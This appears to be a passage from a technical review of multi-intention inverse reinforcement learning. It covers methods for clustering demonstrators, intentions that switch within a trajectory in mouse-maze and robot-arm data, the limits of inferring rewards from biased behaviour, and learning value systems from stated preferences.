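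Choi and Kim combined this process with Bayesian IRL in 2012. On their highway simulator, the method found 3.1 clusters on average for three driving styles and lost 0.36 units of value, compared with 0.52 for separate fits and 4.53 for EM with the correct K. The separate fits also used Bayesian IRL, so they are a fairer test of grouping than EM. On the grid, grouping did not help when each demonstrator had few trajectories.

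On the *Mario Bros* recordings, the method found five clusters for four players. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's, which Choi and Kim count as its only error. But the fifth cluster held a single trajectory from the player who killed enemies and avoided coins. Its reward penalized coins less than the reward for that player's other two trajectories did (−0.42, compared with −1.00). One trajectory isn't enough to tell whether the player cared less about avoiding coins in that game or the difference is noise.

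To score a proposed reward, the algorithm must calculate the long-run value of every action under that reward. Choi and Kim saved time by adjusting each reward in a direction likely to improve it instead of solving a full IRL problem, and their method converged much faster than EM on the grid. However, calculating the action values requires a model of the environment, and Mone and colleagues note that the amount of computation required has limited the use of such methods in continuous spaces.

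Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined the restaurant process with EM and maximum entropy IRL. Their algorithm updates each reward by a single step per round and resamples the memberships to remove unlikely groups before spending time on them. On a grid with three rewards, it took 7 rounds on average to find the correct number of groups, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's method. In a driving grid with 25 aggressive and 25 evasive trips, it reached two groups within 20 rounds, whereas a version with K fixed at 2 often put every trip in one group. The algorithm still computes a policy for every group in every round, and a round took 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a single pooled reward.

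In a robot simulator, the algorithm split trips driven in the same two styles into five clusters, of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 trips. Rajasekaran and colleagues match the two large clusters to the two styles and regard the other ten trips as inconsistent demonstrations caused by the way they generated the driving. If so, the small clusters are useful because they keep those trips from affecting the two main rewards. With real drivers, though, the same result could mean two common intentions and three rare ones.

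*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) builds a preference for few groups into the objective. The method maximizes the entropy of the trajectories within each group, as maximum entropy IRL does, minus the entropy of the group sizes, which is lowest when one group contains every trajectory.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that removes blemished onions from a conveyor belt. On a visit to a real processing line, they had seen workers either pick up and inspect single onions or roll several at once, which is faster but less accurate. The method found both techniques in most runs and only one in a few. By inspecting onions, the robot removed 3 of 12 blemished ones, compared with 4 for the demonstrator and 2 for a robot trained with Choi and Kim's method. By rolling them, it removed 6, compared with 8 and 5. The average value lost was also consistently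 lower than with Choi and Kim's method. The robot sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly because the method had learned too low a weight for avoiding this.

Arora and colleagues merged the grouping and the reward fitting into one optimization because solving the maximum entropy problem again after every change to the groups would have been slow. They leave open how well this method scales to more actions and tasks.

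All three methods define the reward as a weighted sum of features that the researcher chooses. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network instead. All the groups share a base network that converts the original features into more useful ones, and each group has its own weights on the result. Even a small group therefore benefits from what the base network learns from the other trajectories. The researchers tested the method on a 32-by-32 grid whose rewards depended on the colours of neighbouring squares, with between one and six true intentions. Fixing K at 2 or 5 led to worse policies when that number was wrong, as it did for the coupled networks on the robot arms. Inferring K made the results less sensitive to the true number of intentions.

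This method takes a lot of computation because each pass through the data requires a policy for each existing group and, for every trajectory, another for a possible new group. With 48 trajectories and three groups, that makes 51 policies per pass. A second version computes a new group's policy only when the restaurant process proposes one, which happens about once per pass at α = 1. Its passes were faster, but it converged more slowly and was less efficient overall. Both versions require a known model of the environment.

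### When the same behaviour serves several intentions

These methods assume that each trajectory serves one intention, but part of a trajectory may look the same whichever intention it serves. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of a driver heading for one of three destinations. The routes to all three follow the same road until the first exit, so a recording that stops before the exit fits all three intentions.

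Forcing each such recording into one group can distort the rewards, as hard sorting did for the commuters. Suppose there are two destinations, A and B, with 20 complete trips to each and 40 recordings that stop before the exit. Drivers use the fast lane half the time, wherever they are going. By chance, the current reward estimate for A gives the fast lane a probability of 51%, and the estimate for B gives it 49%. If every recording must go to its best-fitting group, A gets all 20 unfinished recordings in the fast lane, and B gets the 20 in the slow lane. The fast lane then accounts for 30 of A's 40 recordings, so refitting gives the fast lane a weight of 1.10 for A and −1.10 for B, although the true weight is 0 for both. If the algorithm instead divided each unfinished recording between the groups in proportion to how well it fits, A's weight would be 0.02.

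A group can also end up with too little data. If A's reward explained all 40 unfinished recordings slightly better than B's, the clustering would assign all 40 to A, and B would have half the data it should. Sorting single steps instead of whole trips would make this worse, because the steps that B's complete trips share with A's could then also be assigned to A.

EM-GAIL, the method of Bighashdel and colleagues, works with single steps and divides each one among the intentions. It trains a policy and a discriminator for each intention, as GAIL does for one, and another network that estimates P(i | s, a), the probability that a step serves intention i. This network learns from the policies' own steps, whose intentions are known. Its estimates for the recorded steps then serve as weights in training the discriminators. With three equally common destinations, a step on the shared road should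 count one third towards each, while a step past the exit may count almost entirely towards one. The method therefore doesn't need to label demonstrations as shared or specific.

InfoGAIL also estimates P(i | s, a), but adds it to the reward that trains the policy:

R = −log(1 − D(s, a)) + λ log P(i | s, a)

The λ term rewards behaviour that reveals the intention. On a road shared equally by n intentions, P is at best 1/n, so a perfectly imitated step loses λ log n. Perfect imitation makes D equal to 0.5, so the first term is 0.69. With three destinations and λ = 1, the reward for driving correctly on the shared road is therefore 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41. In EM-GAIL, the reward is 0.69 however many intentions share the road. The proof applies to a perfectly trained system and does not guarantee that training will produce one.

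The penalty does little harm if every driver has to cover the same shared stretch, but if drivers can choose another route, a side street that reveals the destination early may receive a higher reward than the road the demonstrators took.

Bighashdel and colleagues measured overlap with a score they call separability, which is the accuracy of a Gaussian mixture at sorting the recorded steps, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect sorting is 1. In a simulated driving task with two destinations, they moved the two paths closer together. InfoGAIL's policies got worse only once separability fell below about 0.2, while EM-GAIL's barely changed. GAIL, which pools all the demonstrations, failed throughout.

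They also tested the methods on simulated robots. The table shows the percentage of recorded steps for which each method identified the correct intention:

| Robot | Intentions | Gaussian mixture | InfoGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 81.6 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 68.3 | 79.5 | 96.5 |
| Reacher | 2 | 88.9 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Reacher | 3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 97.1 |
| Reacher | 4 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 96.8 |

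The threshold of 0.2 does not apply to the robots. With four targets, Reacher's separability was about 0.37, but InfoGAIL was already no more accurate than the Gaussian mixture.

EM-GAIL's high scores also imply that the robots' intentions shared little behaviour. When two intentions produce a step equally often, any method will assign it to the wrong one about half the time, so an accuracy of 96.8% on Reacher means that at most 6.4% of its steps were of this kind. The robot results are therefore mainly evidence that EM-GAIL can separate groups with complicated shapes. The driving task is a better test of overlap because its two paths can nearly coincide.

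EM-GAIL took 8.7 seconds per round on Reacher, compared with 8.4 for InfoGAIL. The researchers gave EM-GAIL the correct K. They did not compare it with a version that forces each step into one group, so the experiments don't measure the kind of distortion in the two-destination example. The researchers also scored the policies and groups, but not the accuracy of the rewards. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also divides each step between intentions, but allows the intention to change during a trajectory.

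### What the inferred number means

The number of groups that a nonparametric method finds depends partly on assumptions made before it sees any behaviour. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, give the number of groups that the restaurant process expects among N trajectories:

expected groups = α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + N − 1)

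| α | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 18.0 |

The data can outweigh this expectation. Rajasekaran and colleagues used α = 3 with 50 trips, for which the expected number of groups is nine. They found two in the driving grid, and got similar results with α as high as 10. In the 2021 experiments with neural network rewards, however, the number of inferred intentions rose with α.

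More data do not always correct an overestimate of the number of groups. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved that when data come from a single bell curve, the probability that the model assigns to there being one group falls to zero as the data grow. This happens because there are so many ways to split off a small group. With α = 1, the prior probability that all n points are in one group is 1/n. The prior probability that one point is separate from the rest is almost the same, 1/(n − 1). Splitting off two points is about half as likely, three a third as likely, and so on, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit as n increases. The data don't rule out such splits, because moving a few points into their own group barely worsens the fit.

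Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) shows that the posterior also does not converge to the true number of components for many other kinds of data, including essentially all discrete families. Trajectories through a grid are discrete, so they probably have the same problem.

In simulations with realistic amounts of data, Chaumeny and colleagues found that the overestimate was small if the model described each group correctly, but could be considerable otherwise. In IRL, that description includes an assumption about how people choose. If people do not choose as the Boltzmann model assumes, extra groups may improve the fit without corresponding to any intention.

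Researchers have several partial remedies. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes earlier work in which estimating α from the data, instead of fixing it, makes the number of groups converge to the true number. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) uses a simpler approach, setting K high and merging rewards that lead to similar behaviour. The researcher then has to decide how similar the behaviour must be for rewards to be merged.

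The number of intentions also depends on the features. Suppose everyone drives slowly in the rain and fast on dry roads. If the features include speed but not rain, the trips seem to serve two intentions. With a feature for speed in the rain, one reward can explain all the trips. Rajasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that separate clusters may indicate a missing feature.

There may also be no true number of intentions. Suppose the weights commuters place on a dry route are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The standard error of each commuter's estimated weight is about 0.2 with 100 trips and about 0.05 with 1,600. The longer records could support roughly four times as many groups, even though the weights don't fall into distinct groups.

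### Why groups can still be useful

Grouping people can improve the estimates even when their preferences vary continuously. Suppose 25 commuters have weights that vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each has recorded four trips. Estimating one commuter's weight from four trips gives a standard error of about 1. The group's 100 trips give its average weight with a standard error of about 0.2, so using that average for any one member leads to a typical error of √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, much smaller than the error from a separate fit. With 400 trips each, separate fits would be better because their standard error would be only about 0.1.

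Choi and Kim's highway results show the same benefit for a new driver. With a single trajectory from that driver, their method lost 0.30 units of value when it drew on the earlier groups, compared with 0.41 when it used the new trajectory alone.

One alternative is to give every trajectory its own reward but assume that all the rewards come from a common distribution, which also pools data across people. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed such a method, but Arora and colleagues describe its calculations as intractable even for toy problems.

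Groups also make the result easier to inspect. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that dividing the observations allows much simpler rewards to explain each part. In the *Mario Bros* experiment, someone who had watched the recordings could compare the five sets of weights with how each player behaved, and could question whether the cluster with a single trajectory should have its own reward.

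## Intentions that change during a trajectory: mice in a labyrinth and robot manipulation

Choosing the right number of clusters does not help if the intention changes during a trajectory. Suppose every commuter takes the dry route on 90% of mornings, to arrive at work clean, but on only 10% of evenings, when the view matters more. If each trajectory records five mornings and five evenings, each commuter takes the dry route on about half of the trips. Grouping whole trajectories cannot separate mornings from evenings, however many clusters the algorithm uses. A typical cluster therefore gets a weight near 0, although the true weights are 2.20 in the morning and −2.20 in the evening.

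Grouping single trips would be hard because, as before, one choice reveals little about the intention behind it. But intentions usually last for several steps, so neighbouring steps help identify the intention at each one. Suppose a preference carries over from one trip to the next with probability 0.95, and someone's trips are dry, dry, muddy, dry, dry. Taken alone, the muddy trip is nine times as probable under the evening preference as under the morning one. Given the whole sequence, a constant morning preference is about 40 times as probable as a switch to the evening preference for that one trip and back.

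### Rewards that switch along the way

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) built this idea into EM in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*. They give the example of a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Their model has several rewards, and the probability of switching between them can depend on where the agent is and what it encounters there. In each round, EM estimates which reward was active at every step, then refits the rewards and the switching probabilities. If the probability of switching is zero, the method reduces to the whole-trajectory EM of 2011.

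In one simulated grid, the agent sometimes gave up at a barrier and turned back. Even when the researchers removed every demonstration that visited one barrier, the algorithm accurately predicted the switching there because it had learned how barriers affect the agent in general.

They also used 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same start and destination, so differences in destination could not create the groups, as they may have in Porto. With two rewards, the algorithm learned one for driving directly to the destination and one for making a detour, whereas whole-trajectory EM learned two rewards that both favoured driving directly. The names fit only loosely, because in the trip Nguyen and colleagues illustrate, the driver is already following the "direct" reward while driving along the detour. The researchers scored all their experiments by likelihood, even the simulated ones, so the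 results don't show how accurate the learned rewards were.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler model of switching. In its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the intentions follow a Markov chain, so the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. As in the commuter example, differences in value can be calculated from choice frequencies when β = 1. If a mouse with a given intention turns left at a junction four times as often as it turns right, turning left is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, units more. Subtracting the difference between the discounted values of the places the two turns lead to gives the difference in immediate reward. The algorithm writes these reward differences as a set of equations and solves them directly, which is faster than adjusting weights gradually.

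A mouse that has just drunk may behave differently from one that drank an hour ago, even in the same place. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore included two kinds of history in SWIRL, the model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. The chance of switching between rewards depends on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on its previous locations as well as its current one. They tested SWIRL on a simulated grid where the agent earned a reward for reaching or leaving a water source, but not for staying there. Only the version with both kinds of history recovered the rewards accurately.

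But the model must then treat every combination of recent locations as a separate state. In a maze with 127 locations, two steps of history give 16,129 combinations and three give about two million. The researcher also has to decide in advance how many steps of history to include.

### A network that keeps track of the past

PRISM replaces both the Markov chain and the fixed window of history with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, feed it the state and action at each step. It updates its summary and produces a weight f_k for each of K intentions, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability that step i serves intention k is then

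w_ik = f_k π_k(a_i | s_i) / (f₁π₁(a_i | s_i) + … + f_Kπ_K(a_i | s_i))

where π_k is the Boltzmann policy for reward k. Suppose the network gives weights of 0.7 to seeking water, 0.2 to going home and 0.1 to exploring. The mouse then turns towards the exit, which has a probability of 0.1 under the water reward, 0.9 under the home reward and 0.3 under the exploration reward. The products are 0.07, 0.18 and 0.03, so the step is 64% likely to serve going home, 25% likely to serve seeking water and 11% likely to serve exploring.

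Training uses a form of EM. As with whole trajectories, the objective splits into parts, so the algorithm can fit the network and each of the K rewards separately. Here, though, the network's weights replace the group sizes, and each step has its own memberships. Sheng and colleagues prove that the split is exact and solve each reward problem with the equations from hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Training on the labyrinth data took about five minutes on a laptop GPU.

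The proof shows that, within a round of EM, fitting the rewards separately works as well as fitting them jointly. EM can still converge to a poor solution over many rounds. In the labyrinth experiment, the researchers also penalized rapid changes in the network's weights, and these penalties are not part of the likelihood that EM maximizes.

The simple membership formula also has a drawback, which is that later steps cannot change the memberships of earlier ones. Suppose a mouse walks along a corridor that leads both to the water and to other parts of the maze, then drinks. In a Markov chain model, the drink raises the estimated probability that the mouse was seeking water in the corridor, whereas PRISM leaves the memberships of the corridor steps unchanged.

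### A hidden frustration counter

The first test used a 5-by-5 grid with known rewards. The simulated expert either heads for a goal in one corner or abandons it and returns to the opposite corner. A hidden counter goes up by one at each barrier, and the probability of switching is 15% times the count, capped at 90%. The counter returns to zero after a switch. A Markov chain over the two intentions cannot represent this dependence on the count.

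The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories and calculated the expected value difference for each inferred reward. The table shows it as an average error over all states and as a loss from the starting state:

| Method | Goal: average error | Abandon: average error | Goal: loss from start | Abandon: loss from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 | 1.74 | 6.02 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two rewards | 2.51 | 6.12 | 1.95 | 6.80 |
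| Same reward solver, one pooled reward | 2.06 | 6.74 | 1.41 | 9.20 |
| Maximum causal entropy, one pooled reward | 5.32 | 6.67 | 3.32 | 9.12 |

The third row shows that one pooled reward had a lower error than PRISM for the goal, although the paper's text states that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions. Separating the intentions reduced the average error for abandoning by 17% and raised it for the goal by about the same proportion. The pooled reward probably resembled the goal reward because the expert spent more time pursuing the goal. Zhu and colleagues found the same resemblance in a similar grid.

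The difference between the first two rows is the benefit of remembering the barriers. For the goal, it is smaller than the variation between repetitions of the experiment. For abandoning, the improvement from 6.12 to 5.60 is only slightly larger than that variation. In the illustrated trajectory, PRISM followed the hidden counter and switched sharply after repeated barriers, but tracking the intention better improved the rewards only modestly.

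### What the mice were looking for

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), mice moved freely for seven hours between a home cage and a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were deprived of water and could get it only from a port at one dead end. The port gave one drop and then nothing for 90 seconds. Ten other mice had water in their cage and got none in the maze.

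For PRISM, Sheng and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's records into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, as Ke and colleagues had done. With K set to 3, both methods found intentions that the researchers named water, home and exploration. The best policy leads to the port under PRISM's first reward, leads to the entrance under the second, and has no single destination under the third.

These names have more support than most names given to groups found without labels. The SWIRL analysis identified the port as a goal without being given its location, and visits to the port usually came near the end of a "water" segment. Rosenberg and colleagues had also sorted the behaviour by hand into nearly the same three categories: direct walks to the port, direct walks to the exit and everything else.

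The mice that had water in their cage provide a control. Zhu and colleagues used shorter trajectories that other researchers had selected and aligned by clustering, and found two intentions in each group of mice. In the thirsty mice, one intention, labelled "thirsty", led to the water port, and the other, labelled "tired", led to the entrance. The mice with free water also had the "tired" intention, but their other intention kept them wandering through the maze. They had no intention that led to the water port, as one would expect if that intention reflected thirst.

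Exploration is harder to interpret as a goal. By the hand-made definition, it took up 84% of the thirsty mice's time in the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple turning habits explained much of it, such as continuing forward and alternating left and right turns. A simulated mouse with four such biases and no goal searched the maze about 87% as efficiently as a real one. It also visited the outer dead ends 1.97 times as often as the inner ones, compared with 2.20 times for real mice. An IRL algorithm given only locations and turns might infer from those visits a reward for being in the outer parts of the maze, although turning habits would produce most of the same pattern.

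On held-out data, PRISM's log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for PRISM with a single reward. The first two figures may not be comparable. SWIRL predicts each action from what came before, but PRISM's network receives the current action before it sets the weights. If the test score uses those weights, it benefits from information about the action being predicted. In the extreme case, if one reward always favoured turning left and another turning right, the network could select the reward that matched the turn it had already received and score perfectly without predicting anything.

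Prediction also continued to improve without a change in the interpretation. In the SWIRL experiments, rewards that depended on three or four locations predicted better than rewards that depended on two, but produced similar segments. A fourth intention mostly split exploration into two parts with similar rewards.

None of these results tests whether the rewards have the right size or shape. Ke and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with an outside measurement only once, in a different experiment where mice wandered around an empty arena. They correlated the rewards with changes in dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and found correlations of 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27 for the five intentions. This is some evidence that two or three of the rewards reflect something in the animal, although dopamine is not a direct measurement of reward.

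### Four phases of robot manipulation

The third test of PRISM used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm to move objects. PRISM needs a limited set of states and actions, so the researchers passed each camera image through a pretrained vision network and used k-means to sort the results into 2,048 states. They sorted the arm's movements into 32 actions in the same way. With K set to 4, the segments corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings.

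The log-likelihood kept improving as K increased, from −2.52 with one reward to −0.82 with six. The researchers chose four because the segments became too short to name beyond that. The size of the improvements is suspicious. Knowing which of K intentions is active can provide at most ln K units of information about the next action, and the gains were close to that limit at every K:

| K | Gain over a single reward | ln K |
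|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The first gain can slightly exceed the limit if the single-reward model predicts less well than it could. Real phases could produce gains like these only if they were about equally common and almost perfectly predictable from the past, and involved almost completely different actions in the same state. A network that just sorted the current actions into K sets could easily produce the same gains. In the labyrinth, the gain with three intentions was only 0.22. The penalties on rapid switching used there may have made this kind of sorting harder, and the researchers did not use them for the robot.

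The names of the phases are not evidence that the method found changes in the person's goal. Closing the gripper is one of the recorded movements, so a group of gripper-closing actions would look like a grasping phase either way. The consistent segments are still useful for dividing up recordings, and Sheng and colleagues suggest using them to prepare data for robots that learn separate skills.

### Intentions or steps towards one

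Someone moving a cup to a shelf reaches for the cup, grasps it and carries it, all for one goal. A single reward for placing the cup can explain all three phases. If that reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.97, as in the robot experiment, a position 30 steps from success is worth 0.40 and one 10 steps away is worth 0.74. Reaching and grasping earn no reward of their own, but they are worthwhile because they lead to more valuable positions.

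This explanation requires the state to record whether the gripper is holding the cup. If two similar images count as the same state, the arm may close its gripper in that state one time and move away another time. A single reward then predicts a mixture of the two actions, while separate rewards for grasping and carrying fit well. So an apparent change of intention may only mean that the model leaves something out, as with the drivers who slowed down in the rain.

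The same applies to the mice. If the state included thirst, a single reward could make water valuable to a thirsty mouse and home valuable to one that had drunk enough. Whether this counts as one intention or two depends partly on how we choose to describe it. But water and home are at least separate outcomes that an animal could want for their own sake, which is not true of closing a gripper.

In another mouse experiment, Zhu and colleagues studied thirsty mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. They found three intentions, "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration", under which the mice chose correctly on 86%, 64% and 56% of trials. The mice presumably wanted water in at least the first and third, and differed in how they looked for it, so "intention" here can mean a way of pursuing a goal as well as the goal itself. The researchers regard choosing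 K, the number of rewards, as a way for scientists to set the level of detail they want. That works for describing behaviour, but it means that K does not show how many things the animal wants.

Ke and colleagues argue that segments of a few seconds are action patterns, such as grooming or sniffing, whereas much longer ones can reflect a decision to pursue a goal. Duration is only a rough guide, though, because a long drive to the airport is still just a step towards a holiday, and a quick grab for a falling glass is a goal in itself.

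A separate reward for each phase doesn't capture why the agent carries out that phase. If the cup is already on the shelf, an agent with the single reward has nothing left to do, but one with the grasping reward may pick the cup up again. The phase rewards also don't determine when to switch phases. PRISM's network learns this from the original environment and may switch at the wrong time in a new one. Splitting the data also leaves less evidence for each reward, as it did with the two elbow positions.

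Some methods describe the phases without treating them as fully separate. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) represents behaviour with a set of reusable patterns whose weights change over time, so different stretches can share patterns. It can recover rewards from those weights, but only in environments with a limited set of states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) divides the records of students and hospital patients into segments, learns a policy for each type of segment, and adds a reward at the level of the whole sequence. This produced better policies than methods that don't segment the records on one educational and three clinical datasets. As with the robot recordings, better policies are not evidence that each segment had its own purpose. A doctor who first stabilizes a patient and then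 treats the infection may have wanted the patient to recover throughout.

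## Errors a whole group shares, and what stated preferences add

Every method so far relies on a rule that connects what people want with what they do, usually the Boltzmann model. If everyone in a group breaks that rule in the same way, the learned reward will be wrong even if the grouping is perfect. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little behaviour reveals about rewards when the rule is unknown.

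### Opposite rewards behind the same behaviour

They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases and false beliefs, so the person's policy is

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy, and any reward can explain it, because some planner would ignore that reward and produce the same policy. A commuter who takes the dry route on 90% of trips may have a weight of 2.20 and usually choose the better route. But the commuter could also have a weight of −2.20 and usually choose the worse route (the Boltzmann model with β = −1), or have no preference and follow a habit.

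Observing people in several environments can reduce the ordinary ambiguity about their rewards, but it may not help with this kind of error, because someone who acts against their own preferences may do so in every environment. Mindermann and Armstrong show that, whatever an assistant does for such a person, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

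Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out explanations with the wrong reward. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A planner that ignores the reward comes close to this minimum, because it needs only the policy and one more instruction. A planner that always takes the most rewarding action also comes close when the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

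A believable pair of planner and reward needs more information, because it has to specify how much of each choice is bias and how much is preference. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a believable reward from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

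The claim that believable pairs are longer is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and program lengths depend on the programming language. The argument about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

Reward learning also needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. Assuming that β is positive is one example, and it rules out the commuter who prefers mud but chooses badly. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labels in machine learning and conclude that nobody can learn human values from unlabelled behaviour alone. Clustering cannot provide these labels because it uses only the behaviour.

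IRL may still work despite this result, since people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them will be enough for an algorithm to infer what people want. But these assumptions are difficult to write down, because judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

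### A pure cluster with the wrong reward

Suppose 30 drivers from one suburb want to reach the station quickly. The main road takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 30, and each minute saved is worth 0.3 units to every driver. They all believe the main road is closed because of an old diversion sign, so they take the main road on only 5% of trips, when they forget about the sign.

The algorithm has an accurate map on which the main road is open. With β fixed at 1, it infers that the main road is worth 2.94 units less than the ring road, since ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. If it has learned the value of a minute from other trips, that value implies the main road should be worth 3 units more, so it assigns the main road a penalty of 5.94 to account for the difference. If time is the only feature, it infers that these drivers like long journeys.

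The cluster is pure, since every driver in it has the same intention. The reward also predicts their next trips well. But a self-driving car that acted on that reward would always take the ring road and lose 3 units per trip.

*Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on what data IRL needs, gives the similar example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. An algorithm might conclude that something along the long route is rewarding. This person plans well but is mistaken about the world, which is a different problem from knowing the facts and planning badly because of a bias. Either problem leads an algorithm to infer the wrong rewards if it doesn't allow for it.

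Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the harm bias can do with a simulated video service. The chance that a user finishes a video depends on how well it matches their preferences and on how well it exploits weaknesses such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When a system had information about both and chose the video each user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of videos, but the average value to them was −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something else. When a system chose the videos users would most enjoy, they finished only about 46%, with an average value of about +3. The researchers chose the formulas, so the numbers are only illustrative. If a cluster of viewers all had a weakness for cliffhangers, IRL would probably infer that they want cliffhangers.

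### How variation can expose a shared mistake

A mistake is easier to detect if some people do not make it. Suppose half of the 30 drivers know that the main road is open. In the Boltzmann model, these drivers take it on 95% of trips. As with the commuters, pooling gives a weight of 0, which fits nobody. Clustering gives one group the correct weight of about 3 and the other −2.94, so from the weights alone the groups appear to have opposite preferences, when in fact they share the same one. But someone who also knew which drivers had passed the diversion sign could guess the real explanation.

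That guess requires assuming that the two groups want the same thing. The drivers who passed the sign may live in a part of the suburb where people dislike the main road for some other reason. The method of Kim and colleagues, which combined 20 demonstrators who each knew a different shortcut, also requires the demonstrators to share a purpose, and it requires them to know different things. If they all wrongly think the road is closed, none of their demonstrations will show that it is open.

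Information can also change over time. If the newspaper reports that the road is open and the misinformed drivers start using it, the researcher can infer that they had wrongly believed it was closed, assuming the news changed their beliefs and not their desires. Without that assumption, a model with switching rewards could explain the same record as a change of intention.

Outcomes can help in the same way. A driver who takes the main road by accident, arrives ten minutes early and uses it from then on has probably learned that it is faster. To draw that conclusion, the researcher needs a record of what happened on the trip and has to assume that the driver didn't just come to like the road.

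In the experiment with social security numbers, the digits vary between people for reasons unrelated to chocolate, so researchers could see their effect. To call that effect a bias, they had to assume that nobody truly values chocolate more for having a higher number. In each case, the behaviour fits both a bias and a real preference, so the assumption has to come from something other than the behaviour.

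Clustering can hide this variation, as it did with the two elbow positions. Behaviour-first and reward-first grouping would both separate the informed drivers from the misinformed ones, so the useful comparison would be between clusters.

### Asking people to compare trajectories

People's stated preferences are another source of information. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people by their answers to questions instead of by their behaviour. Each person sees pairs of trajectories and says which one they prefer overall and which is better on each of several named values, such as safety or comfort.

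The model learns one reward function for each value, and the whole society shares these functions. Each group has its own weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The reward for group l is then

R_l(s, a) = w_l1 R₁(s, a) + … + w_lm R_m(s, a)

where R₁ to R_m are the value rewards. This is the weighted sum of features from ordinary IRL, except that the algorithm learns the features and people's answers give them names. One group might put 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on comfort, while another does the reverse.

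The probability that someone prefers one trajectory to another follows the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model applied to the total rewards of two options.

The method assumes that people largely agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. If half the society thinks safety means driving slowly and the other half thinks it means keeping pace with traffic, the shared safety reward will be a compromise.

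Three scores describe the result, and all of them use the fraction of pairs that two rankings order differently:

- *Coherence* is the average agreement between the shared value rewards and people's answers about each value.
- *Representativeness* is the average agreement between people's overall preferences and their group's reward.
- *Conciseness* is the disagreement between the two most similar groups. If their rewards order 5 pairs in 100 differently, it is 0.05.

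High conciseness means that no group is nearly a copy of another, which should discourage unnecessary groups. The algorithm tries to make the value rewards as coherent as possible and then to minimize

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

This formula does little to limit the number of groups. Raising representativeness from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the score, while doubling conciseness from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers it by less than 5%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't consistently minimize the number of groups.

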